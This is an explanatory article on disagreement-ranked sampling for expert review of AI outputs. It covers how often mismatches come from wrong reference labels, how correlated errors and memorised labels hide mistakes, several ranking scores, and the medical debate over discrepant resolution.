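# Disagreement-ranked sampling for expert review of AI outputs against reference labels

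## What a disagreement between a model and a reference label can mean

Disagreement-ranked sampling is a method for choosing which outputs of an AI system human experts should check. Evaluators usually score a model with a program that compares each output with a stored answer and counts the matches. The stored answers also contain mistakes, but few projects can pay experts to recheck thousands of them. Evaluators therefore often rank cases by how far the output diverges from the stored answer and send experts the top of the list. A case may rank high because the model made a mistake, because the stored answer is wrong, or for some other reason.

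In one test of word meaning, a system reads a word in context and picks one sense from a dictionary's list. One item used the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", and the reference label for *study* was the activity of inspecting something closely. Three leading language models instead picked the written document that reports the findings. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave the item to three professional lexicographers, who worked separately and did not know the reference label. All three chose the document. The sentence alone allows either reading, but the text that follows refers to "the report".

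The sense a model picks is its *output*. The *reference label* is the stored answer that evaluators score the output against; in other tasks it may be an answer key, a clinical reading or a set of software tests. The *true answer* is what a correct and fully informed judgement of the case would give, and it may differ from the reference label. Nobody can look up the true answer, so a *reviewer*, the expert who rechecks a selected case, can only judge what it is. If the lexicographers judged correctly, the three models were right about *study*, but evaluators using the old label would count all three as wrong.

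A reference label can differ from the truth, a problem medicine has long faced. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the "best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present, and it allows for standards known to be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients.

### Five verdicts on a disagreement, two states of an agreement

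A *disagreement* is a case where the model's output and the reference label do not match. The reviewer gives each disagreement one of five *verdicts*: the model is right, the reference is right, neither is right, both are acceptable, or there is not enough information to decide.

All five verdicts occur in practice. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten well-known data sets, including ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They showed each flagged image to five crowd workers and asked whether it contained the object in the stored label, the object the model proposed, both or neither. Their categories closely match the five verdicts.

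| Verdict | Workers' answer | Flagged ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | At least three of five see the stored label | 2,524 (46%) |
| Model right | Majority for the model's label | 1,428 (26%) |
| Both acceptable | Majority for both | 597 (11%) |
| Neither right | Majority for neither | 293 (5%) |
| Undecidable | No majority | 598 (11%) |

The mix depends heavily on the task. Among 1,310 flagged film reviews, which were labelled "positive" or "negative", the workers reached no majority on 552. A split among crowd workers only roughly indicates that a case is undecidable, since better-informed people might have settled some of them. Experts split too. The lexicographers in the word-meaning study reached no consensus on a sense for 29 of the 363 items they saw. On another 27, at least two of them answered that no listed sense fitted or that the item was defective.

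Some disagreements fit none of the five until someone specifies the question the label is meant to answer. *DeepFact* (2026), a project on automated fact-checking, examined 29 disagreements on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In 12 of them, the abstract supplied as evidence did not support the stored verdict. Such a label is wrong if the question was whether the abstract supports the claim, but it may be correct if the question was whether the claim is true. Of the other 17 cases, the experts felt unable to resolve seven, and they sided with the model in four of the remaining ten.

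The verdict also determines who acts next. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that starts without assuming that either the model or the label is correct. Label errors go back to the human raters, ambiguous cases lead to a revision of the guidelines, and model errors go to the people improving the model.

An *agreement* is a case where the output and the label match. Either both are right or both are wrong, and the second case is a *shared error*. The FDA warns in its guidance that two tests can likewise agree and both be wrong. In the word-meaning study, a shared error occurred with the word *inherent*, whose stored label was a sense meaning roughly "present but not readily apparent". The outputs of two of the three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, matched that label, but all three lexicographers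 rejected it in favour of "existing as an essential constituent". An evaluator who had run either of those models alone would have recorded a match and not sent the item for review. It reached the lexicographers because the outputs of variants of another model, GPT-5.5, differed from the label.

### How often the reference is to blame

For yes-or-no labels, the probability that the reference label is wrong in a given disagreement, before anyone reviews the case, can be calculated from two error rates. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the reference label is wrong and *m* the share in which the model is wrong. Assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reference label is correct.

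With only two possible answers, output and label differ exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right. The reference alone is wrong in a share *r*(1 − *m*) of all cases, and the model alone in a share *m*(1 − *r*). The share of disagreements in which the reference is wrong is therefore

*r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000 cases are wrong. A model that errs on 20% of the cases produces 190 disagreements through its own mistakes, and another 40 come from wrong labels. The label is therefore wrong in 40 of 230 disagreements, or about 17%. A model that errs on 2% of the cases produces 19 disagreements through its own mistakes, and another 49 come from wrong labels, so the label is wrong in 49 of 68, or about 72%. When the model and the labels have equal error rates, the label is wrong in half of the disagreements.

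Both calculations use the same labels, with the same 50 mistakes, but the better model makes fewer mistakes of its own. A team that learned to treat every mismatch as a model failure when its model was right 80% of the time will misread most mismatches once the model is right 98% of the time. This change is hard to see in the automatic score, because the score counts model errors and label errors alike. The model with a 2% error rate matches the label in only 93.2% of cases.

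The formula holds only if the model's errors and the annotators' errors are independent across the whole set of cases. If "yes" is rare, and both the model and the annotators miss it more often than they raise false alarms, their errors will cluster on the true "yes" cases even if they are unrelated within that group. The calculation then has to run separately for true "yes" and true "no" cases.

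### Why errors coincide

Independence is a convenient assumption and usually a poor one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models judging the same claims, and the algebra they used holds for any two sources of yes-or-no answers. The share of cases in which both are wrong, *s*, is

*s* = *rm* + *ρ* √[*r*(1 − *r*)] √[*m*(1 − *m*)]

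where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of errors. The first term is what independence predicts and the second is the excess. The range is wide. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors coincide in 0.5% of cases, but the overlap can reach 5%, at which point the more accurate source never errs alone.

Given *s*, the share of disagreements in which the reference is wrong is (*r* − *s*) / (*r* + *m* − 2*s*). The next table shows the two worked cases under independence and with a correlation of 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of paired models, so 0.3 is not extreme, although the correlation between a model and a set of human labels could be much higher or lower.

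| Model error rate | Correlation | Only reference wrong | Only model wrong | Both wrong | Reference to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 14 | 164 | 36 | 8% |
| 2% | 0 | 49 | 19 | 1 | 72% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |

*Counts per 1,000 cases, with 5% of reference labels wrong.*

When the model's errors and the label errors are correlated, a disagreement is even more likely to be the fault of whichever side errs more. Correlation also hides errors among the agreements, which now include 36 of the 50 wrong labels with the weaker model and half of the model's 20 mistakes with the stronger one.

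Some of this overlap arises without any contact between the two sides, because cases differ in difficulty. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows this for separately written versions of a program, which engineers hoped would not fail together. A case's difficulty is the proportion of programmers whose version fails on it. Two versions drawn at random both fail on that case with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaged over all cases, this probability equals the square of the mean failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. So the versions fail independently only if every case is equally hard. Suppose nine cases in ten cause no failures and the tenth causes half of all versions to fail. The average failure rate is 5%, and two versions fail together on 2.5% of cases, where independence predicts 0.25%. A case's difficulty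 may differ between a model and an annotator, so for them the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it with each other, and the versions then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. One of the shared faults was a geometry error. Three points that form an angle lie on a straight line when the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of these two cases.

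Reference labels and models often depend on the same incomplete evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the label was a human reading of the same image the model received, or its origin could not be established. Many of these lesions do not show on an ordinary dental X-ray, so the reader and the model can miss the same lesion and agree. One commercial product had a sensitivity (the share of lesions it detects) of 92.3% against readers of the same image and 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from shared error, and Alkhattab and Bokhary stress that a same-image study cannot measure the dependence between the reader's errors and the model's.

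Models are also trained on the same kind of labels that are later used to test them. The most direct evidence comes from speech recognition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) located errors in the reference transcripts of European Parliament recordings and checked whether 11 models repeated them. The six best-scoring models reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors, while the models with clearly worse scores reproduced at most 10%. For instance, the transcripts regularly leave out an audible "thank you, Mr President", and so do the high-scoring models. Hard audio does not fully explain this, because many of the models reproduced the errors less often when a generic synthetic voice read the same words.

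When a question has more than two possible answers, the model and the reference label can both be wrong and still disagree, in which case the expert's verdict is "neither right". Extra options reduce shared errors less than one would hope, because wrong answers tend to cluster on the same tempting option. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Both results compare models with one another, so they bear most directly on reference labels that another model wrote. For human labels, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared classifiers with a full human relabelling of ImageNet. The median classifier disagreed with only 53% of the wrong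 labels and reproduced the rest, even though it had 1,000 classes to choose from.

Shared errors distort the score as well as the review. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that an imperfect reference commonly makes a classifier look worse than it is when errors are independent, and better when they are strongly correlated. For overall accuracy on yes-or-no labels, output and label match in a share 1 − *r* − *m* + 2*s* of cases, while the true accuracy is 1 − *m*. The score therefore overstates the model's accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the reference's errors. The 20% model in the table, whose true accuracy is 80%, scores 77% with independent errors and 82% with correlated ones.

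### Finding errors and estimating how many there are

People commission expert reviews for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find wrong cases, so that they can repair a benchmark or see where a model fails. The other is to estimate how many labels or outputs are wrong.

A search for errors should focus on the cases where errors are most common. Reviewers get the cases with the highest *disagreement score*, which measures how strongly a model or set of models disagrees with the reference label, and success is measured by how many errors they find per hour. An estimate needs a sample that represents the whole data set, including agreements. Every case must therefore have a known, nonzero chance of being reviewed, called its *selection probability*, which is fixed before the draw. Reviewing only the highest-scoring disagreements gives all other cases a selection probability of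 zero, so the results can't support an estimate for the whole data set.

The rate of wrong labels among disagreements can be very different from the rate across the whole dataset. Guo selected the ImageNet images where all 66 classifiers in a group disagreed with the reference label. Among those with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% across the whole set. Reviewing such images is therefore an excellent way to find wrong labels, but using their error rate as an estimate for the whole set would overstate it by a factor of more than five.

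Dividing the number of confirmed errors by the size of the full data set, instead of the flagged part, underestimates the error rate. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 label errors among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 5.8%, and presented their counts as a lower bound because nobody had checked the images the algorithm did not flag. Guo used two human relabellings of the full set, which gave error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. Part of that difference comes from different rules for what counts as an error.

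Philippov and colleagues had lexicographers review the 363 items that models had flagged. The lexicographers replaced the label on 211 of them (58%), and the project dropped another 56. Philippov and colleagues describe the flagging as a search heuristic and decline to derive an error rate for the full set of 4,917 items from it. The 58% measures how well the flagging worked. No lexicographer looked at the other 4,554 items, which kept their old labels.

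## Ranking cases by how strongly the model rejects the label

A reviewer who can check 200 of 10,000 cases needs to see the most likely errors first. A disagreement score ranks the cases in that order. Some scores need only the model's answer, while others need its probabilities or the answers of many models.

### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is plain mismatch, which is 1 if the output differs from the reference label and 0 if it matches. It works with any system, even one that returns only an answer, but it does not rank the disagreements. If a model's outputs differ from 1,500 labels, all 1,500 cases tie, and a reviewer with time for 200 has to choose among them at random.

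Many classifiers also return a probability for each possible label. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, compared several scores that use these probabilities. Write *p*ₖ for the probability of label *k* and *y* for the reference label. The first score is simply *p*ᵧ, the probability of the reference label. The second is the margin between that label and the best alternative:

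*p*ᵧ − max *p*ₖ, taken over all *k* other than *y*

The third score divides *p*ᵧ by the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. Kuan and Mueller scale the entropy so that it equals 1 when all labels are equally likely. For all three scores, a lower value means stronger disagreement.

Suppose three photographs all have the reference label "cup", and the other options are "bowl", "jug" and "vase".

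| Photo | Cup (the label) | Bowl | Jug | Vase | Margin | Probability ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.94 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.58 | 0.46 |

The three scores rank the photos differently: A, B, C by the probability of the label; A, C, B by the margin; and B, A, C by the entropy score. Photo B might show a teapot, which none of the four labels fits. The margin puts B last because the model has no clear alternative, so this score tends to miss cases where no label fits. The entropy score ranks such cases higher, but it can also rank cases where the model is merely uncertain above a confident rejection like A. The probability of the label puts B second, and does not distinguish a case with one strong rival label from a case with many weak ones.

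On real label errors, the choice among these three scores often matters little at the top of the list. Kuan and Mueller measured "lift at 100", which is how many times more common wrong labels are among the 100 top-ranked cases than in the whole set. One of their tests used a version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with fresh human labels, in which about 9% of the labels are wrong. With the most accurate model, all three scores reached a lift of 11.1, the highest possible at this error rate, so practically all of the top 100 labels were wrong. Two scores that measure only the model's uncertainty, without using the reference label, reached 5.8 and 5.0. A model can be unsure of its answer without rejecting the label, or reject the label with confidence. These two scores did slightly better than the others at the top of a list of food photographs, but poorly overall.

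### Counting rejections

A team with several models can count how many of them reject the label. A team with one model can run it repeatedly and count how often its answer differs from the label, for instance by sampling ten answers from a language model or showing a classifier ten different crops of a photograph. Guo tried both approaches on ImageNet. Requiring more classifiers to reject the label, or requiring one classifier to reject it on more random crops, raised the share of wrong labels among the selected images along roughly the same curve.

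Counting how many models failed gives only a coarse ranking. All 66 of Guo's classifiers failed on the same 1,892 images, so the count doesn't show which of these to review first. Models also share errors, so 66 failures are much weaker evidence than 66 independent failures would be. A rule that requires every attempt to fail has another problem, which is that it drops a case after one lucky match. Guo took the wrongly labelled images that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified and gave it 324 zoomed crops of each. For 78% of these images, at least one crop produced the stored label. When there are many attempts, ranking by the share that failed is safer than requiring all of them to fail.

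It also matters which models fail. Suppose the three weakest of six models miss one question and the three strongest miss another. Both questions have a failure count of three, but the first pattern is what a hard question produces, while the second suggests a wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the correlation between success on a question and a model's total score. The paper proves that this correlation must be positive if a single ability underlies all the scores, so a negative value is a warning sign. To flag questions, it combines this correlation with two statistics on how results for one question correlate with results for the others. Across nine benchmarks, experts found evident flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

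The proof assumes that all the questions measure a single ability. In a benchmark that mixes unrelated skills, a sound question can correlate negatively with the total score. The method also cannot assess a question that every model fails, because a correlation requires some variation in the results. A plain count of failures ranks those questions first, so the two methods complement each other.

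### Confidence-weighted votes of language models

Counting rejections ignores how confident each one is. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, average probabilities instead. In their main test, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judged whether a text is factually consistent with a source, using 160 examples from each of four data sets. Each model answered every example under four differently worded prompts, with "0" for inconsistent and "1" for consistent. The team averaged the probability of each answer over all eight combinations of model and prompt. The answer with the higher average is the ensemble's prediction, and that average is its confidence.

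Four votes of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.58 for "consistent" average 0.86, and four votes of 0.55 average 0.55. A count would record both cases as four votes to zero. If the reference label is "inconsistent", ranking by the average puts the first case well above the second.

Two experts then judged the disagreements separately, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and discussed the cases where they differed. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

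| Data set | Task | Disagreements, of 160 | Label wrong | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |

In one BEGIN example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text read "She is the nominee in 2016." The stored label was "inconsistent". The ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

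The experts sided with the ensemble more often as its confidence rose, and above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. At lower confidence, the experts usually upheld the label but still found some errors. Adding more models and prompts made error detection better and more stable. The sample was small, with about 180 disagreements spread over five confidence bands, and the experts were two of the paper's own authors.

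Some commercial models do not provide their probabilities. Nahum and colleagues suggest estimating them from repeated samples. Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) did this with seven models on 1,097 records from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules. In one task, high-confidence answers differed from the reference label in at most 5% of cases. Medium-confidence answers, which only two models gave, differed in 33% and 100% of cases. Stated confidence is therefore somewhat informative, but many cases tie because there are only a few levels.

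### Numbers, grades, records and free text

For a numeric output, the raw difference from the reference value is a poor score, because the same gap can be trivial for one case and alarming for another. A standardised difference divides it by the variation one would expect anyway:

*z* = |output − reference − *b*| / *s*

Here *b* is the model's usual offset, such as reading 2 mm too high, and *s* is the typical spread between two careful measurements of the same thing. Suppose a model with no offset measures one lesion at 14 mm against a reference of 10 mm, and another at 68 mm against 60 mm. If repeated readings vary by about 1 mm for small lesions and 5 mm for large ones, the scores are 4 and 1.6. The smaller lesion is reviewed first, although its raw difference is half as large. The weak point is *s*, because a standard deviation calculated from the disputed data includes the errors the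 review is meant to find, and a few misplaced decimal points can inflate it enough to hide all the others. Repeat measurements, or a median of the absolute differences, are safer.

Ordered grades also require some tolerance for small gaps between the model's answer and the label. Nahum and colleagues also tested their method on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries rated from 1 to 5. They treated the crowd workers' median as the reference label and the experts' median as the true answer. They counted only gaps of two or more grades as disagreements, because including one-grade gaps would have flagged over half of the data set. This rule misses one-grade errors even where they matter, such as at a pass mark. It also ignores how the model spreads its probability across the grades. If the label is 2 and the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to grades 2, 3 and 4, its top answer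 is only one grade away, so the rule doesn't flag the case. The expected gap, Σ *p*ₖ|*k* − *y*|, is 1.3, which ranks the case above one where the model is certain of grade 3 and the gap is 1.

The more fields a record has, the more likely the model is to disagree with the label on at least one of them. If each of ten fields has an independent 2% chance of a harmless mismatch, 18% of correct records will contain at least one. Adding up the field scores pushes long records up the ranking, while using only the largest score ignores how many fields differ. Ranking individual fields and showing the reviewer which one is doubtful is often better.

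Before disagreements can be ranked, each part of the output has to be matched to the corresponding part of the reference. In object detection, where labels are boxes drawn around objects, a program pairs boxes that overlap enough. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, used such a comparison to find pedestrians that annotators of KITTI, a set of street scenes, had missed or boxed badly. They tested it on 330 such errors, identified by carefully re-annotating 1,497 images. However low the confidence cut-off, one detector proposed boxes for at most 186 of these errors and another for at most 260. The worse detector missed 44%, and the share missed rose to as much as 66% when small pedestrians were included. At a cut-off of 0.95, the comparison found very few errors. A pedestrian absent from both the label and the output produces no mismatch to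 rank.

Two free-text answers can mean the same thing without sharing a word. For example, the reference answer may be "paracetamol" and the model's answer "acetaminophen", which is the same drug. Ranking therefore has to start with an equivalence check. A program can handle differences in numbers, units and spelling, and a language model or a person can judge whether the remaining pairs mean the same thing. Only pairs that fail this check count as disagreements. If the model is sampled repeatedly, the score is the share of its answers that are not equivalent to the reference.

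Skipping this step or doing it badly does particular harm to a ranking. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists faulty grading as a separate kind of bad item, alongside wrong keys and ambiguous questions. If a checker accepts only "0.5" and every model writes "1/2", every model is counted as rejecting the key, and the item goes to the top of the ranking. A reviewer who sees only the question and its key will find nothing wrong. Truong and colleagues point out that detecting a grading fault takes more work because it requires reading the models' outputs.

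### Weighting the score by what an error would change

The scores so far treat all errors alike. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this is a serious problem. Biodiversity credits pay landowners partly according to the variety of species that cameras record. Labeling cattle as a lion can add a rare species and raise the payment, while confusing two common, closely related species may change little. In the paper's data from Kenya, the submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which expert correction reduced to 4.94.

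One way to include consequences is to multiply each possible correction by its cost:

priority = Σ *q*(*v*) × *c*(*y*, *v*)

where *q*(*v*) is the estimated probability that *v* is the true answer and *c*(*y*, *v*) is the cost of leaving label *y* in place when it is. Suppose a record says "lion" with a 10% chance of being cattle, at a cost of 50. Another gives one species of gazelle with a 60% chance of being a different one, at a cost of 1. The priorities are 5 and 0.6. An unweighted score would send the gazelle to the expert first.

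Lin and colleagues use a related table of how much each pair of submitted and verified labels contributes to the final score. Because they want to estimate that score, they favour groups of records whose contribution is most uncertain, rather than those with the largest expected loss. Using a fixed loss for each pair of labels is also a simplification for a diversity index, because removing the only lion in the data changes the index more than removing one of 500.

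Weighting requires more accurate probabilities, because the ranking then depends on their values and not just their order. If the model assigns 10% when it should assign 1%, the case's priority is ten times too high. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and a single very large one can fill the list with improbable cases. It helps to write the weights down before looking at the outputs.

### How many errors a ranked list contains

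For a ranked list, Truong and colleagues define *precision at k* as the share of the first *k* cases that reviewers confirm as errors, and *sensitivity at k* as the share of all errors that those *k* cases contain. Sensitivity at *k* is the list's *coverage*. Reviewing the first *k* cases is enough to calculate precision, but calculating coverage also requires knowing the total number of errors.

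Guo could calculate both from the first of the two full ImageNet relabellings. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set (the base rate), *f* the share of images selected, *c* the coverage and θ the share of selected images whose label is wrong. The wrong labels in the selection, as a share of all images, are *f* × θ if one starts from the selection and π × *c* if one starts from the errors. These are the same images, so

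θ = π*c* / *f*, and therefore *c* = θ*f* / π

| Selection | Share of images | Label wrong | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 23.5% | 28% | 59% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers are wrong | 14.6% | 38% | about 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 are wrong | 11.5% | 42% | about 43% |
| All 66 are wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

*The last column follows from Guo's figures by the formula above. Shares of wrong labels exclude images that the relabelling left undecided.*

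The strictest selection, the images that all 66 models get wrong, is the most efficient but the least complete. Reviewers would find a wrong label in three of every five images but miss four-fifths of all wrong labels. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the selection contains only 3.8% of the images and could hold at most 34% of the wrong labels even with a perfect ranking. Reviewing every image that the ResNet-50 gets wrong would uncover 59% of the wrong labels but require more than 11,000 reviews. Under the second relabelling, 69% of the images in the strictest selection have a wrong label, but they account for only about a sixth of all wrong labels because there are more wrong labels overall.

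The precision of the next batch is a better guide to how far down the list to go than the precision of the list so far, which is higher. Lowering the threshold from all 66 classifiers disagreeing with the label to at least 50 adds about 3,800 images, of which about a third have wrong labels. Lowering it again to 40 adds about 1,600 images, of which about a quarter have wrong labels. Below that cut-off, the rate is around 6%. As a rule of thumb from Guo's data, halving the selected share raises the rate of wrong labels among the selected cases by a factor of about 1.4 and reduces coverage by about 30%.

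A continuous score finds wrong labels nearly as well as a unanimous vote. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the label, and kept as many as the vote had selected. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% for the vote, and the two lists shared 77% of their images. Averaging is usually more practical because it ranks the images within the list, which can then be cut at any length.

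When a more accurate model disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Labels were wrong in 18% of the disagreements for AlexNet, an early network, and in 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers, as the calculation from the two error rates in the previous section would suggest. The exact figures vary by dataset. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images built in the same way, 67% of the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label had wrong labels, and these made up about 41% of all the wrong labels in the set.

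Coverage can be low for text as well. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several probability-based signals with expert labels for 373 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Flagged questions were much more likely to be flawed than randomly selected ones, but each signal found only two to four of the nine flaws, and nine is too few for a precise estimate.

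### When the ranking fails

Models also reject correct labels when a case is hard, so these cases appear at the top of the ranking alongside wrong labels. Of the images that all 66 classifiers failed, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name a different one and be marked wrong. Another 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model named. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions and checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to results from an earlier question that the models had not seen. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, adds ambiguous wording and defensible alternative answers as reasons why nearly all models fail a question. A score based on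 answers alone cannot separate these causes, so an expert reviews the list.

Restricting the possible answers can make a selection smaller without making it more precise. ImageNet-A is a collection of difficult photographs that a classifier got wrong when choosing among 200 classes. Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet images of those classes. It selected 2.3% of them, and 24% of the selected labels were wrong. With all 1,000 classes available, the same rule selected 6.9%, and 28% of those labels were wrong. The restriction cut coverage from about 30% to 9% without improving precision, because it removed confusions with the other 800 classes for both correct and wrong labels. The same risk exists whenever the true answer is missing from a multiple-choice list, because the model has to pick something and may pick the answer marked correct.

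Calibration is another weak point. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, a model that is uniformly overconfident still puts the cases in the right order. Poor calibration causes errors when a team applies a fixed cut-off or averages models whose probabilities mean different things, because a model that always answers with 99% then dominates the average. Nahum and colleagues checked each of their models separately. With Llama 3, higher confidence was a clear sign of a wrong label, while with Mistral the relation was flatter. Kuan and Mueller tried correcting for a model's tendency to give some classes higher probabilities than others, and found no reliable improvement. Reviewing a few dozen cases from different parts of the list is a quick way to check whether the score helps to rank them.

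Ranking by disagreement fails worst when the model has learned the wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10N and compared their answers with the training labels. In a version with 16.5% wrong labels, the model disagreed with 17.7% of the labels after two passes through the data, but only 0.1% after 40 passes. The wrong labels were still there, but the model now reproduced nearly all of them, so a list of disagreements would have been almost empty.

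Something similar seems to have happened to a public benchmark. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed 400,000 scanned documents and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The best published model disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels. If the test labels have the same error rate as the rest, those disagreements could catch at most about 11% of the wrong ones. Larson and Leach also found that 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, which makes it easier for a model to learn a label without learning the task.

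The usual remedy is to score each case with a model that was not trained on its label. Kuan and Mueller split the data into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a commercial language model, which may have been trained on the benchmark. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge this and note that memorisation would make a model repeat label errors, so their method would find too few of them.

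Li and colleagues propose another remedy for when only the finished model is available. They look at which parts of the network a case would change if training continued, rather than at the model's answer. This signal remains useful even after the model has memorised wrong labels, and at least 93% of the labels it flagged on CIFAR-10 were wrong. However, the method works best on blatant errors. On a version with 100 classes, it found 54% of the labelling errors between unrelated classes, but only 28% of those between similar ones.

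## What is missed when only disagreements are reviewed

A ranking determines which disagreements experts see first. A team with enough money could send them every disagreement, but the agreements would still go unchecked, including any where the model's output and the reference label are both wrong. Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s, when many laboratories evaluated new tests by *discrepant resolution*. The laboratory runs the new test and an established test on every specimen. Where the two results differ, it runs a third test, the resolver, and replaces the established test's result with the resolver's. It then calculates the new test's accuracy against the updated results. An AI team does the same when it has experts recheck a model's mismatches, corrects the labels they find wrong and publishes a new score.

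### The dispute in medical testing

Laboratories adopted discrepant resolution because new chlamydia tests, which amplify the bacterium's DNA, could detect infections that older tests missed. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains that many specimens from infected people may therefore be positive on the new test and negative on the reference test. Scoring the new test against the reference counts each of these correct detections as a false alarm. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of infections but appears to detect only 67% because of errors in the reference.

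Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that discrepant resolution introduces its own bias. It overestimates a test's sensitivity (the share of infected people the test detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears), even if the resolver never makes a mistake. Hadgu advised laboratories not to evaluate tests this way.

Researchers then debated whether this upward bias roughly offsets the downward bias from a faulty reference, which would make discrepant resolution better than leaving the reference uncorrected. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the two biases cannot be relied on to offset each other. The resolved figures are higher than the original ones, but either set can be closer to the truth. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that the method usually overestimates a test's performance, by an amount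 that depends on how accurate the tests are.

The FDA raised the question with its advisory panels in 1998, published draft guidance in 2003 and issued the final version in 2007. The agency agreed with the critics, calling discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". The guidance is not binding, but in it the FDA advises companies not to present the revised results table.

### The FDA's example of 220 patients

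The FDA illustrates the problem with a made-up study of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The last two columns of the table show the patients' true status, which evaluators would not normally know.

| New test | Established test | Patients | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
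| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. An evaluator using discrepant resolution sends the other nine to a resolver, which in this example is always right. The resolver agrees with the new test on eight of them: five patients with the condition whom the established test missed, and three without it whom the established test flagged. The evaluator corrects the established test's results for those eight, which raises agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

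| Measure | Against the established test | After resolving disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 95.9% (211/220) | 99.5% (219/220) | 96.4% (212/220) |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% (40/44) | 97.8% (45/46) | 86.3% (44/51) |
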